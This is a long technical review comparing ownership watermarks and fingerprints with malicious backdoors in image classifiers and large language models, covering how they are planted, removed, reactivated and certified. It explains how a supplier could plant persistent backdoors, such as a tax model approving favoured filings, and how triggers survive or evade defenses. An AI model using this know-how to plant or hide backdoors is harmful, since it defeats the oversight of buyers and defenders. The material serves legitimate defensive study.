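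If only one trigger survives, the owner cannot prove ownership, because an unrelated network matches at least one of the 100 labels with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%.

One surviving trigger can be worth much more to an attacker than to a watermark owner. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the U.S. tax authority buys a model to screen tax filings, with human auditors checking only the filings it flags. The supplier secretly trains the model to approve every filing from a list of favored people. If the list has 100 names and cleaning the model removes the backdoor for 99 of them, the remaining person can still cheat. A reasonable goal for the defender is to remove the advantage of being on the list, not to catch every fraudulent filing, since even a clean model makes mistakes.

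The defender's test is therefore stricter than the thief's, but both implications still hold. A method that reduces every planted behavior to the level of a clean network also removes every mark, and a method that leaves a mark with 30 matches has failed the defender's test. A method that works for a thief may not work for a defender. Leaving 28 matches is enough to defeat an owner who needs 29, but leaving 28 on the tax model could let 28 people cheat.

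The figure of 30 also depends on the labels being random. Aiken and colleagues studied a mark for a CIFAR-10 network whose triggers were pictures of the handwritten digit 1, all labeled "airplane". During training, a clean network classified as many as 52% of these pictures as airplanes. Aiken and colleagues argue that an owner must exceed the highest rate that clean networks reach, so 30% would not prove ownership for that mark.

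### Choosing the triggers

An owner can use any input as a trigger, but a thief who runs the service can filter out strange inputs. Głuch and colleagues therefore require that no remover within the size limit can tell a mark's triggers from ordinary data. Abstract images don't meet this requirement. However, Liu and colleagues note that a suspect may not know that a judge is testing the model, so a thief has to filter all the time.

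An attacker has less freedom in choosing the trigger. It usually has to fit an input that the attacker needs the network to misclassify, and it has to go unnoticed by whoever runs the system. In another version of the tax example, the supplier makes the model approve a fraudulent filing if the address is written in a secret form, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The filing looks normal, so a filter for strange inputs won't catch it.

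Formal models also differ in how the input is chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose it, and contrast this with a model by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues in which it is chosen at random.

Abstract images are easier to filter but harder to remove by retraining. A defender who reconstructs a sticker trigger can put the sticker on ordinary stop signs and retrain the network to call them stop signs, but a pattern of swirls has no correct label to restore. Aiken and colleagues found that work on backdoor removal rarely deals with such triggers. Their method relabels the reconstructed images with the class that seems least likely to be the planted one. A wrong guess could strengthen the mark, so they stop early if the class that first looked most suspicious later looks least suspicious.

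### Protection against forgery

An owner needs a mark that survives removal, and must also convince a judge that no stranger could have produced the same evidence. The judge therefore can't just lower the threshold to catch more thieves. Liu and colleagues add that the judge should set a single threshold for all claims before receiving any, with no exception for an unusually convincing case.

In the running example, the number of planted labels the thief has to change, out of 100, depends on the threshold, as the last column below shows. Lukas and colleagues tested random trigger sets of this kind on 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks and calculated a threshold of about 15%, accepting a 5% risk of a false match. The false-match probabilities below come from the binomial formula.

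| Matches the judge requires | Chance that an unrelated network passes | Labels the thief has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 4% | 85 |
| 29 | Below 1 in 10 million | 72 |
| 90 | Negligible | 11 |

These probabilities don't cover a cheat who commits in advance to adversarial images that fool many networks.

Attackers mostly don't have this problem, since nobody asks them to prove that they planted the backdoor. One exception is the supplier in the tax example, who could charge people for the address that gets their filing approved. That business would fail if customers could find the address themselves.

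An unremovable backdoor is therefore not necessarily a usable watermark. A natural trigger such as the tennis ball might be very hard to remove, but it also works on clean networks, so it can't show who owns a network.

### Control over useful inputs

A watermark owner needs a response that a judge can recognize, and the response doesn't have to serve any other purpose. If the network labels a pattern of swirls "automobile" as the owner planned, that counts as one match. A thief can remove the match by changing the label to "ship", even though "ship" is no more correct.

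Changing one wrong answer to another may not help a defender. A car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign is still dangerous, even if the attacker wanted it to read a speed limit. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested three defenses on traffic signs, adjusting the triggers after each defense had finished. One defense was best at preventing the attacker's chosen answer, but the networks gave the correct answer about as often under all three.

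On the other hand, a defender can ignore inputs that nobody will ever use. A traffic-sign reader could be safe on every real sign and still give the planted labels for 100 abstract images. A thief has to change those labels to remove the watermark. This limits the first implication, since a defense that beats every planter on real signs rules out an unremovable mark only if it also covers the inputs that the mark uses.

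### Data, computing power and access

Researchers usually assume that a thief has little labeled data, because a thief with plenty could train a new network. Lukas and colleagues gave a third of the training data to attacks that modify a stolen network. Aiken and colleagues gave their removal method as little as 0.6% in most of their main tests. A defender may have far more data. Aiken and colleagues describe earlier work on backdoor defense in which the victim has the full training set and only wants to avoid retraining.

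Computing power was a weak barrier to removal in these experiments. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training their ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented processor and cost $43, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. A watermark offers little protection if it only withstands attackers who have less than $43 to spend. Withstanding attackers who can't afford to train their own network means more when training costs millions.

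Data mattered more. Removing a mark by retraining or transfer learning on ImageNet required at least 500,000 images from the same kind of data, although the thief could label them with the stolen network. The same mark could therefore be impossible to remove with 10,000 images and easy to remove with a million. A claim about either task needs to state both limits.

The available methods also depend on access to the network's weights. Pruning and fine-tuning require the weights, which a buyer usually has and a thief may have copied. Distillation and the defenses of Goldwasser and colleagues need only the network's answers, so a thief without the weights could still use them.

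The acceptable loss of accuracy can also differ. Someone reselling a stolen photo classifier may accept a drop of five percentage points, while a carmaker removing a backdoor from a traffic-sign classifier may not.

### Suppressing the behavior or removing its trace

If the owner can only query the stolen network, the thief just has to stop the network from giving the planted answers to the owner's triggers. Traces of the mark matter only if the owner can examine the weights, for example under a court order, and has a mark that a judge can read in them.

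A backdoor defender has more reason than a watermark remover to worry about traces left after removal. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that backdoors remained dormant in networks after defenses had apparently removed them. An attacker could reactivate them by adjusting the trigger, even with only query access. The attack was less effective when defenders added noise to every query.

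*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* repeated the query-only test with unlimited queries and access to the network's full probabilities. Its defense kept the success rate of the adjusted triggers below 50% in only half of the cases. This doesn't prove that a dormant backdoor caused every success, since small adjustments can also fool clean networks. Researchers can also look for traces by retraining the cleaned network and checking how easily the planted behavior returns.

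An owner can't use adjusted triggers to prove ownership, because the dated commitment fixes the original images. A dormant backdoor can therefore remain useful to an attacker even when it no longer works as a watermark.

### Which side has the harder task

The table gives an overall judgment based on these comparisons, and particular cases can differ.

| Difference | Who has the harder task | Why |
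|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scheme | Usually the defender | The thief may know which scheme to attack, while the defender has to prepare for all of them. |
| Success threshold | The defender | One working trigger can be enough for an attacker, but an owner needs more matches than chance would produce. |
| Choice of trigger | The thief when retraining, the defender when filtering | Abstract images have no correct label to restore, while an attacker's triggers often look like ordinary inputs. |
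| Protection against forgery | The defender | The owner's threshold has to exclude false claims, so a thief can stop before every trigger fails. |
| Control over useful inputs | The defender on real inputs, the thief on meaningless ones | The defender has to restore correct answers but can ignore inputs that nobody uses. |
| Data, computing power and access | Usually the thief | A thief often has less clean data and may not have the weights. |
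| Suppression or full removal | Usually the defender | An attacker can adjust triggers to revive a dormant backdoor, while an owner has to use the committed ones. |

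## Removing marks from image classifiers

A thief who holds the marked ten-class network can keep training it, delete parts of it, or use its outputs to train a replacement. Each approach is also a backdoor defense. In tests on image classifiers, the results depend mostly on how much clean data the remover has and how much the method assumes about the triggers.

### Fine-tuning

Adi and colleagues tested their mark mainly against fine-tuning, which they expected a thief to try first because it is common and takes few resources. They let the thief fine-tune with as many images and as many passes over them as the owner had used for training. If the owner had added the mark while training from scratch, the trigger success rate stayed about the same after all four versions of fine-tuning. Marks added to an already trained network survived less well. On CIFAR-100, their trigger success rate fell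 dramatically when the last layer was reset and every layer retrained.

The test was gentler than the amount of data suggests. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the rate they had used at the end of training, when it is lowest. Ngo and colleagues later fine-tuned networks carrying five kinds of mark, including this one, at three different rates, and all five marks weakened.

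Adi and colleagues also retrained marked networks for a new task, classifying photographs from STL-10, which has ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10.

| Original task | New task | Accuracy on the new task | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

Even the lowest figure, 24 of 100 triggers, is overwhelming evidence that the network was copied. With a thousand classes and random labels, an unrelated network would match that many with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. But the retrained network no longer has the original classes, so Adi and colleagues had to reattach the old output layer to count the matches. An owner who can only query the stolen network can't reattach that layer.

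Users of the new classifier never see the old labels, which is some reassurance to a defender. But the trigger may still disrupt the classifier's predictions, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign network for Swedish signs.

### Writing a second mark over the first

A thief could also try to overwrite the owner's mark with a new one. Adi and colleagues used a second set of 100 abstract images to add a new mark to a network that already carried one, training for as long as they had for the first set. When they then fine-tuned the network, the second mark faded sharply, while the original survived and its success rate rose slightly. This fits the earlier result, because a second mark is necessarily added to a finished network.

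This is a problem for a defender who hopes to displace an unknown backdoor with a harmless one. A dishonest supplier plants the backdoor during the original training, while the defender can only add one afterward, so further training is likely to wear away the defender's backdoor first.

Overwriting did more damage to the mark that Uchida and colleagues wrote into the weights, probably because the new message changed the same weights that held the old one. Training on a second set of abstract images need not interfere with the first in this way. A defender could remove a backdoor more effectively by retraining the network on the attacker's triggers with harmless labels, but would first need to find something close to those triggers.

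### Reconstructing the trigger

Aiken and colleagues adapted a backdoor defense called Neural Cleanse for this purpose. It searches for the smallest change that pushes clean images into a given class. For class y, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize

loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ|m|

over the available clean images x. The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to y. The second grows with the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The defender repeats the search for every class. A class that needs only an unusually small patch is suspicious, because a planted trigger provides exactly this kind of shortcut.

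Aiken and colleagues then add the reconstructed trigger to clean images and compare each neuron's average activity with and without it. They set the incoming weights of the neurons that respond mainly to the trigger to zero. Finally, they retrain the network on clean images and on the reconstructed triggers with new labels. Their results for one round on CIFAR-10 were:

| Mark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success after | Rate in clean networks | Share of training data used |
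|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on images | 90.24% | 87.65% | 1.4% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Noise on images | 89.01% | 84.14% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Unrelated images, one label | 89.77% | 85.34% | 16% | 52% | 0.6% |
| Abstract images, added after training | 91.55% | 88.25% | 7% | 12% | 10.8% |
| Abstract images, planted from the start | 91.85% | 84.73% | 7% | 12% | 10.8% |

Every mark's rate fell below the rate that clean networks reach, so the owner could no longer use any of them to prove ownership. But in the last row, removal lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, so the attack would count as failed under the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues. Planting the mark from the start therefore gave the owner some protection.

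The reconstructed triggers were poor copies. One reconstruction of a text trigger was unreadable, but retraining on it still removed the mark. Aiken and colleagues consider this a flaw in the marks, because only retraining on something very similar to the real trigger should erase a mark. The flaw is useful to a defender, who has no original trigger to compare with the reconstruction.

It is hard to know when to stop, because neither a thief nor a defender can measure how well the secret triggers still work. Aiken and colleagues tried up to ten rounds and recommend no more than three, since later rounds mostly reduce accuracy. One clean image per class was sometimes enough for handwritten digits but completely inadequate for CIFAR-10.

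The method also assumes a certain kind of trigger. Its search is well suited to a small patch that sends every image to one class, but not to 100 unrelated images with separate labels. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to drop this assumption. Their method constructs images for each class from the network itself, adjusting them until the network responds strongly. They reason that if the network has memorized its triggers, this process should recover something like them. Fine-tuning then makes the network forget the recovered images.

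The recovered images also contain features that the network needs for ordinary pictures, so Lu and colleagues use the activity of individual neurons to sort the images into stand-ins for triggers and stand-ins for ordinary images. They train the network to forget the trigger stand-ins while continuing to train it on the ordinary ones. If all triggers share one label, the researchers can also find the planted class, because the network's loss varies more smoothly for that class than for others.

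This method removed all ten marks it was tested on, using less than 2% of the training data. For five of them, it needed no data. The data-free version works only for marks with a single planted label, so removing marks that use abstract images with random labels still requires some clean pictures. The stolen networks kept at least 90% of their performance. If that means 90% of the original accuracy, the network in the running example could fall from 93.81% to about 84.4%, again a larger drop than Lukas and colleagues would allow.

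Lu and colleagues' method removes any of ten marks without knowing which is present, which is much closer to what a defender needs than ten specialized tools. But they designed it for marks planted by owners, who usually choose triggers that look very different from ordinary images of the assigned class and plant enough of them to make a convincing claim of ownership. An attacker might need only one working trigger, and can make it look ordinary.

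### Distillation

Distillation doesn't require a search for triggers because it discards the old weights. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes a thief who has only query access and unlabeled images from the same domain as the owner's training data. Distilling the marked network into one with random starting weights took 20,000 to 30,000 queries, few enough that rate-limiting queries would be a weak defense.

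On CIFAR-10, trigger success fell from nearly 100% to 8.1% for text stamped on images, 3.4% for added noise and 20% for abstract images. Accuracy fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. On handwritten digits, trigger success fell below 10% for all three marks, and accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

Shafieinejad and colleagues call this full removal, but the abstract images are a borderline case. A rate of 20% is twice the chance rate for ten classes. It would still meet the threshold of about 15% that Lukas and colleagues calculated for this kind of mark on CIFAR-10, but not the stricter requirement of 29 matches out of 100.

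The copying took 158 to 244 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes for training the marked networks, so the thief saved the work of labeling data but no computing time. A thief with the weights could remove the mark much faster. Strong regularization, which pushes the weights toward zero, first suppresses the mark, and fine-tuning on the network's own earlier outputs then restores the accuracy. This attack matched the accuracy of the copying attack in 20 to 33 minutes.

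This faster attack more directly challenges Adi and colleagues' persistence assumption that removal should take as long as training. However, the experimenters stopped the regularization phase when trigger success fell to about 10%, and a real thief can't observe that number. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest using a detector instead. They trained a small network on 294 examples to tell marked digit classifiers from clean ones by their weights, biases and average activity, and it classified all 33 test networks correctly. But anyone who can train hundreds of accurate networks for a task has little reason to steal one. The detector makes more sense as a service, which they also propose, or as a tool for a defender who expects a known kind of backdoor.

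Distillation suits a defender who has plenty of unlabeled images but few labels. The defender uses the suspicious network only as a teacher and never deploys its weights. The images must not contain the trigger, though. If an attacker adds photos of stop signs with the trigger sticker, the teacher will label them as speed-limit signs and the new network will learn the backdoor from those labels.

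Shafieinejad and colleagues also found that less of the mark carried over to a copy when the marked network was more accurate. With text marks, for example, the owner assigned one class to an extra 10% of the training data. A less accurate network may then favor that class in general, and a copy can inherit this bias even if its training data doesn't include the text.

### Eleven marks and 29 removal methods

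Most of these tests pair a few marks with one attack, using settings the experimenters chose. Lukas and colleagues instead collected 29 removal methods and tested them on 11 marks under common rules. They tried several settings for each mark and each attack, and treated the choice of settings as a game. The attacker's payoff is the accuracy of the cleaned network if the mark is gone, and zero otherwise. The owner picks the settings that make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, so a mark that fails this test fails even with the best of the settings tried for it.

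On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the watermarking scheme could remove any of the marks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the marks lowered accuracy by at most two points for ten marks and three for the entangled mark of Jia and colleagues.

The methods fall into three groups, with quite different costs.

- **Changing the input**, for example by blurring each image before the network sees it, often weakened a mark without removing it. Blurring and reconstructing images did remove the abstract-image and noise marks on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.
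- **Changing the weights** removed every mark except Jia's on ImageNet, and usually needed less data and time than training a new network.
- **Training a new network** on the old one's answers removed the most marks. On CIFAR-10, distillation into a network with random weights needed about 20,000 images, and transfer learning needed about 5,000.

Some successful attacks exploit the way an owner reads a particular mark. Uchida and colleagues, for instance, read each bit from the sign of a sum over averaged filters. Lukas and colleagues subtract λ times the average filter from every filter. The average w then becomes

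w − λw = (1 − λ)w.

If λ is greater than 1, every sum changes sign and every bit flips. In practice, the attack takes a smaller step, adds a little noise and fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. This was the only method of changing the weights that removed Uchida's mark. It requires knowing how the owner encodes the message, information that a backdoor defender doesn't have.

Lukas and colleagues state that one attack, transfer learning, removes every watermark on CIFAR-10. It did remove all ten marks that owners had placed in the network itself, but their detailed results list one exception, a scheme called DAWN. They describe a different attack as the only one that removes DAWN on that dataset. DAWN is unusual because it acts while the service is running, not during training. It returns wrong answers to a small share of queries so that anyone who copies the service learns those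 errors. The copier can get around this by querying several cropped or flipped versions of each image and averaging the answers.

On ImageNet, only the combination of transfer learning and label smoothing removed all 11 marks. Lukas and colleagues found this combination after seeing which marks survived each attack. A defender can use it without knowing what mark or backdoor the model contains, but the experiment didn't test it against a backdoor designed to resist it.

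Another weakness of transfer learning as a defense is that it starts from someone else's network, which could have its own backdoor. The defender has to trust that network or clean it first. Lukas and colleagues point out that such networks are easy to download. This helps a thief more than a defender, because a thief is unlikely to care about a stranger's dormant backdoor as long as the owner's mark is gone.

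The attack also failed when the attacker queried the model with images from a collection outside the original domain. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the marks remained in the copy, and on ImageNet, the copy never became accurate.

### Entangled marks

Distillation removes a mark when learning the ordinary task doesn't also teach the planted behavior. Jia and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the two share internal features. They choose two similar classes, stamp a secret pattern on images from one (the source), and label those images as the other (the target). An extra loss term trains the network to mix its internal responses to stamped images with those to ordinary ones. The two groups of responses are entangled if their members are, on average, closer to the other group than to their own.

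If a watermark shares features with ordinary classification, suppressing the neurons behind it also harms classification. Copying the network with clean images uses many of the same features, so it may copy the mark too.

Jia's mark survived distillation on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the copy had the original architecture. With a different architecture, it survived only on ImageNet. Transfer learning removed it on both datasets. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the mark lies in low-level features, such as simple shapes and textures, which a transferred network has already learned from another task.

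Ngo and colleagues also found that the mark could survive copying. In their test, the thief had the owner's training images and trained a copy on them, using the marked network's answers as labels. The copy gave the planted answer for 65.5% of noise triggers, 69% of unrelated images and 65% of adversarial images. The 69% may overstate how much of the mark survived, because those triggers were pictures of house numbers labeled "airplane", and Aiken and colleagues had found that clean CIFAR-10 networks often classify pictures of digits as airplanes.

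A dishonest supplier could use the same training method for an attack. Its triggers are stamped pictures of ordinary objects, which suit an attacker better than abstract images. The method requires control over the training itself, so someone who can only add bad examples to a dataset could not use it. It also lowers accuracy. Among the schemes Ngo and colleagues compared, networks with the entangled mark were the least accurate on the ordinary task, so a buyer with a strict accuracy check might reject them.

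An overall accuracy check can miss damage confined to one class. Lukas and colleagues saw some networks lose the ability to recognize an entire class while a mark was being planted. On ImageNet, losing one of a thousand classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers recommend measuring accuracy for each class separately, and someone buying a traffic-sign classifier should do the same.

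### Training against changes to the weights

According to Ngo and colleagues, Gan and colleagues found many networks that had lost the mark even though their weights were close to those of the marked network. Fine-tuning can reach one of these with a small change to the weights, so an owner could try to make the mark work in all the nearby networks too.

During training, the method repeatedly looks for a small change δ to the weights that does the most damage to the mark, then adjusts the network so that the mark survives it. In outline, it solves

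min over w of [L_clean(w) + α · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_trigger(w + δ)].

L_clean measures errors on ordinary images, and L_trigger measures errors on the planted labels. The limit ρ sets the size of the neighborhood, and α sets how much weight the mark gets. The inner search finds only bad changes that it can reach in a few steps, so a worse one may exist.

Ngo and colleagues compared this mark with four others on CIFAR-10, using 200 triggers per network, four kinds of trigger image, and both single and multiple labels. They tested ResNet-18 and the newer vision transformer, but could run only three of the five schemes on the transformer. Gan's mark held up well on the transformer under gentle fine-tuning. Across all the tests, however, every scheme weakened and none was consistently best.

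The method would probably make a malicious backdoor more persistent too. The formula is the same whether the triggers are abstract images or stop signs with stickers, and a supplier who trains the network can easily add the extra term. The method is designed to withstand a defender who only fine-tunes at a low learning rate. It doesn't directly address distillation, which replaces the weights completely. Even so, when Ngo and colleagues copied a transformer with Gan's mark, the copy gave the planted answer for 73.5% of adversarial triggers and 47% of noise triggers. A defender shouldn't assume that a copy is clean just because it has new weights.

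In their comparison of labels, triggers that all carried one label usually survived fine-tuning better than triggers with several labels, perhaps because the network has less to memorize. This result also favors attackers. An owner who chooses a single label gets weaker evidence, since a clean network may favor that label by accident. An attacker who wants the network to read every stickered sign as a speed limit already uses one label and doesn't have to prove ownership.

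### Certified marks

Bansal and colleagues provided a mathematical guarantee instead of searching for harmful changes. Their method uses randomized smoothing, which averages the behavior of many copies of a network, each with random noise added to its weights.

Let S(w) be the average trigger success rate over these noisy copies, where the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ. Suppose a remover changes the weights by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual guarantee for this technique is

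S(w + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(w)) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ for which the right-hand side still meets the judge's threshold τ. Solving for it gives

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S(w)) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Suppose S(w) is 99% and the judge requires 29%. Then R = σ · (2.33 + 0.55), or about 2.9σ. No change shorter than this can push the average below 29%. If the judge requires 90%, R falls to about 1.0σ.

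The guarantee is strict but covers only small changes to the weights. In a network with 10 million weights, changing every weight by one thousandth of σ produces a total change of about 3.2σ, which is outside the larger radius. The random noise moves the weights about a thousand times farther than that. The mark survives the noise because random changes rarely point in the most damaging direction, but the guarantee must also hold against a remover who finds that direction.

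Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much a network has changed. Swapping neurons within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs, but it may move the weights far outside the certified radius while the mark stays intact. Distillation also moves the weights outside the radius, but it may remove the mark.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy copies of the network. A judge needs the stolen weights to make those copies, so the certificate doesn't directly cover a check of the network's own answers through a web service. Ngo and colleagues found that the certified mark weakened under fine-tuning, as the other marks did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only limited changes to the weights.

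A supplier could certify a malicious backdoor in the same way, since the bound applies to any set of triggers. Training would take longer, because each step averages over many noisy copies of the model. The certificate would barely hinder a defender, who can make changes much larger than the certified radius. Training with noise might still make the backdoor harder to remove beyond that radius, but the experiments on marks give little reason to expect it to survive every kind of fine-tuning.

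### Marks that come back

Ngo and colleagues also found that a mark can return after fine-tuning has weakened it. They trained the fine-tuned networks for 30 more passes on the owner's original training data, without any triggers. In many cases the trigger success rate rose again, sometimes to 100%.

They explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the weights and low ground means few errors. The marked network sits in a valley where it performs well on both ordinary images and triggers. Gentle fine-tuning moves it up the side of the valley, but the original data then pulls it back down toward the old position, where the triggers also work.

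The size of the earlier steps therefore matters. At the lowest fine-tuning rate, the mark recovered in every scheme that used noisy, unrelated or adversarial images as triggers. At higher rates, recovery was less reliable. Marks triggered by unrelated images recovered most clearly, and those triggered by text stamped on ordinary pictures recovered worst. Ngo and colleagues suggest that stamped pictures share too many features with the images used for fine-tuning and retraining, which interfere with the mark.

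An owner could use this in a dispute, but someone would have to retrain the suspect network. An impartial examiner with access to the weights could do it, or the owner could if the thief's service lets customers fine-tune the model. The judge should also retrain some clean networks for comparison. The success rate sometimes swung widely during retraining, so the judge should decide in advance when to count the matches.

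The result suggests that routine maintenance could restore a backdoor without any action by the attacker. For example, a company might fine-tune a purchased network, find that a suspected trigger no longer works, and later bring the backdoor back by updating the network with data from the original training set. Ngo and colleagues tested ownership marks after ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how often a backdoor would return after a dedicated backdoor defense.

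Mixing some original data into fine-tuning from the start helps a network remember its earlier task. On ResNet-18, this preserved marks made with noisy or unrelated images much better, especially the entangled mark. It didn't help on the vision transformer and sometimes made the mark disappear faster.

Retraining on the original data did not restore marks in copied networks. A copy starts from different weights and converges to a different minimum of the loss, and retraining on the owner's data does not move it out of that minimum. A defender with the resources for distillation therefore has some protection against a backdoor returning through retraining, provided that the copying removed the backdoor.

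### Conflicts with other protections

A customer who buys a marked network may clean it as a precaution against backdoors. Any cleaning method that works well enough can also erase the owner's mark, and the owner can then no longer trace a later leak to that customer. The owner could ask customers not to clean their networks, but they would then have to trust that the owner planted nothing else.

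Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. Many developers want it for security reasons unrelated to ownership, but it can also remove a watermark. Lukas and colleagues found that adversarially training a copy removed a mark called Blackmarks, which had survived transfer learning on ImageNet.

Adversarial training can also make an innocent network look stolen. In a scheme called Frontier Stitching, the owner creates adversarial images and trains the network to label them correctly. A suspect network counts as marked if it labels enough of them correctly. Unmarked networks already match many of the labels, so Lukas and colleagues had to set the threshold at 53% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. A competitor's network that was adversarially trained will tend to match even more, even if the competitor never had access to the owner's network.

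## Ownership fingerprints in large language models

A large language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An owner can therefore plant a whole sentence as the answer to a secret prompt. An unrelated model has almost no chance of producing that sentence, so a single match can be stronger evidence than dozens of matching class labels.

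Researchers call such a mark a fingerprint. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains that the term used to cover only methods that identify a model without changing it. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fingerprint planted in the model is the backdoor watermark that the IBM team introduced for image classifiers in 2018.

### Planting a secret answer

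Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues published in 2024, is an early scheme that most later papers attack or use for comparison. Each secret prompt is written as an instruction to decrypt a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters, with a hint that this is a fingerprint message. Eight different jumbles share the same planted answer, a short sentence ending in the Japanese word for hedgehog.

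The owner fine-tunes a finished model on these pairs. For a prompt q and an answer r made of n tokens, training lowers

−Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log p(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

This sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) reproduced the scheme with 25 passes over the data, enough for a model to memorize the pairs.

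Training on these pairs alone might teach the model to answer "hedgehog" to any jumble, so the owner adds other random jumbles in the same template, with the reply "I am sorry, this is a random message". This precaution later gave thieves an easy way to avoid the planted answer.

Other schemes use less conspicuous prompts. Chain & Hash (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) trains a model to give specific one-word answers to unusual but readable questions. A cryptographic hash determines the answers, which makes false ownership claims harder. Implicit Fingerprint (2025) hides the owner's message in the wording of a normal-looking reply.

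### Checking through a chat interface

To test a suspect service, the owner sends the secret prompts like any other customer and reads the replies. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to decide whether a reply matches the planted text. The strictest requires the reply to begin with that text. A looser one accepts the text anywhere in the reply, and the loosest looks only for a keyword such as "hedgehog". A looser rule is harder for a thief to evade but makes accidental matches more likely.

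The number of matches an owner needs also varies widely. Gloaguen and colleagues counted Instructional Fingerprinting as present if one of the eight prompts worked. They also tested Scalable Fingerprinting, which plants unlikely but coherent answers to 1,024 ordinary questions, and there they required

m ≥ 1024/3 + √((1024/2) · ln(1/α))

exact matches, where α is the accepted probability of a false claim. This is Hoeffding's inequality again, with an assumed one-in-three chance that an unrelated model matches each answer. For α = 0.001, the formula gives 341.3 + 59.5, so the owner needs 401 matches. A model that still gives 400 of the planted answers fails the check, even though a backdoor defender would hardly call it clean.

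The operator of a service can also disable a fingerprint by accident. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each customer's message, and these instructions can suppress the planted answer while leaving it in the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a system prompt that told the model to advertise a company's name before answering, and checked for the fingerprint five times on each model. Instructional Fingerprinting failed all five checks on a model with 1 billion weights, passed one on a 3-billion-weight model and passed all five on an 8-billion-weight model. Two other, more elaborate system prompts defeated it on all three models.

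### Changing the weights

MEraser grew out of SEAM, a 2023 backdoor defense that retrains a suspicious model on random data until it forgets both its normal task and any backdoor, then restores the normal task with clean data. Zhang and colleagues say a language model would not recover from forgetting that much, so they do less retraining on random data.

One removal method shuffles the replies in 300 conversations so that none fits its prompt. Fine-tuning the model on these mismatched pairs weakens the fingerprint, which is a memorized link between a secret prompt and its planted answer. The method then fine-tunes the model on 600 ordinary conversations to repair the damage to its normal replies. The remover doesn't need to know the secret prompts, the planted answers or which weights hold the fingerprint.

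Zhang and colleagues tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models and three fingerprinting schemes. In all nine combinations, the trigger success rate fell from 100% to 0% after training on the mismatched data and remained at 0% after the repair.

The repair was less complete. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text and equals

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

so a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. For Llama 2 with Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity rose from 4.80 to 17.33 and then fell to 7.31. For AmberChat, another of the models, it ended at 9.10, more than twice the original 4.26. Another table in the same paper gives a much smaller final increase for Llama, from 4.62 to 4.72. With the two other schemes, the repaired models had lower perplexity than before removal,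 perhaps because planting the fingerprint had itself damaged them.

A thief can also prepare the removal once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on mismatched data using an unmarked base model, then added it to fingerprinted versions of that model. This removed the fingerprint in most cases, but in one case 37.5% of the triggers still worked. A defender could use such an adapter as a routine precaution against backdoors, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on ownership marks.

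Both kinds of remover have trouble choosing the settings. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* that MEraser needed different training settings for different schemes. As with image classifiers, a remover who doesn't know the triggers can't tell when to stop.

Merging takes less compute because it needs no further training. The thief averages the weights of the stolen model with those of another model of the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues merged Llama 2 with a version specialized in mathematics, using weightings from 4:6 to 6:4. This removed Instructional Fingerprinting completely but left more than half of the Chain & Hash triggers working. Fu and colleagues merged a marked model with a clean counterpart. On Mistral, the merge removed no fingerprints. On Qwen, an equal mixture removed Instructional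 Fingerprinting, but mixtures of 4:6 and 6:4 left it intact. This inconsistency makes the Qwen result a poor basis for a general rule about merging.

### Why the fine-tuning results conflict

Ordinary fine-tuning gives even less consistent results. The table shows what remained of two fingerprints after further training on general conversations or instructions.

| Test | Weights in the model | Training data | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
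|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 6,000 conversations | All triggers worked | No triggers worked |
| Fu and colleagues | 7 billion, two models | 52,000 instructions | All triggers worked | All triggers worked |
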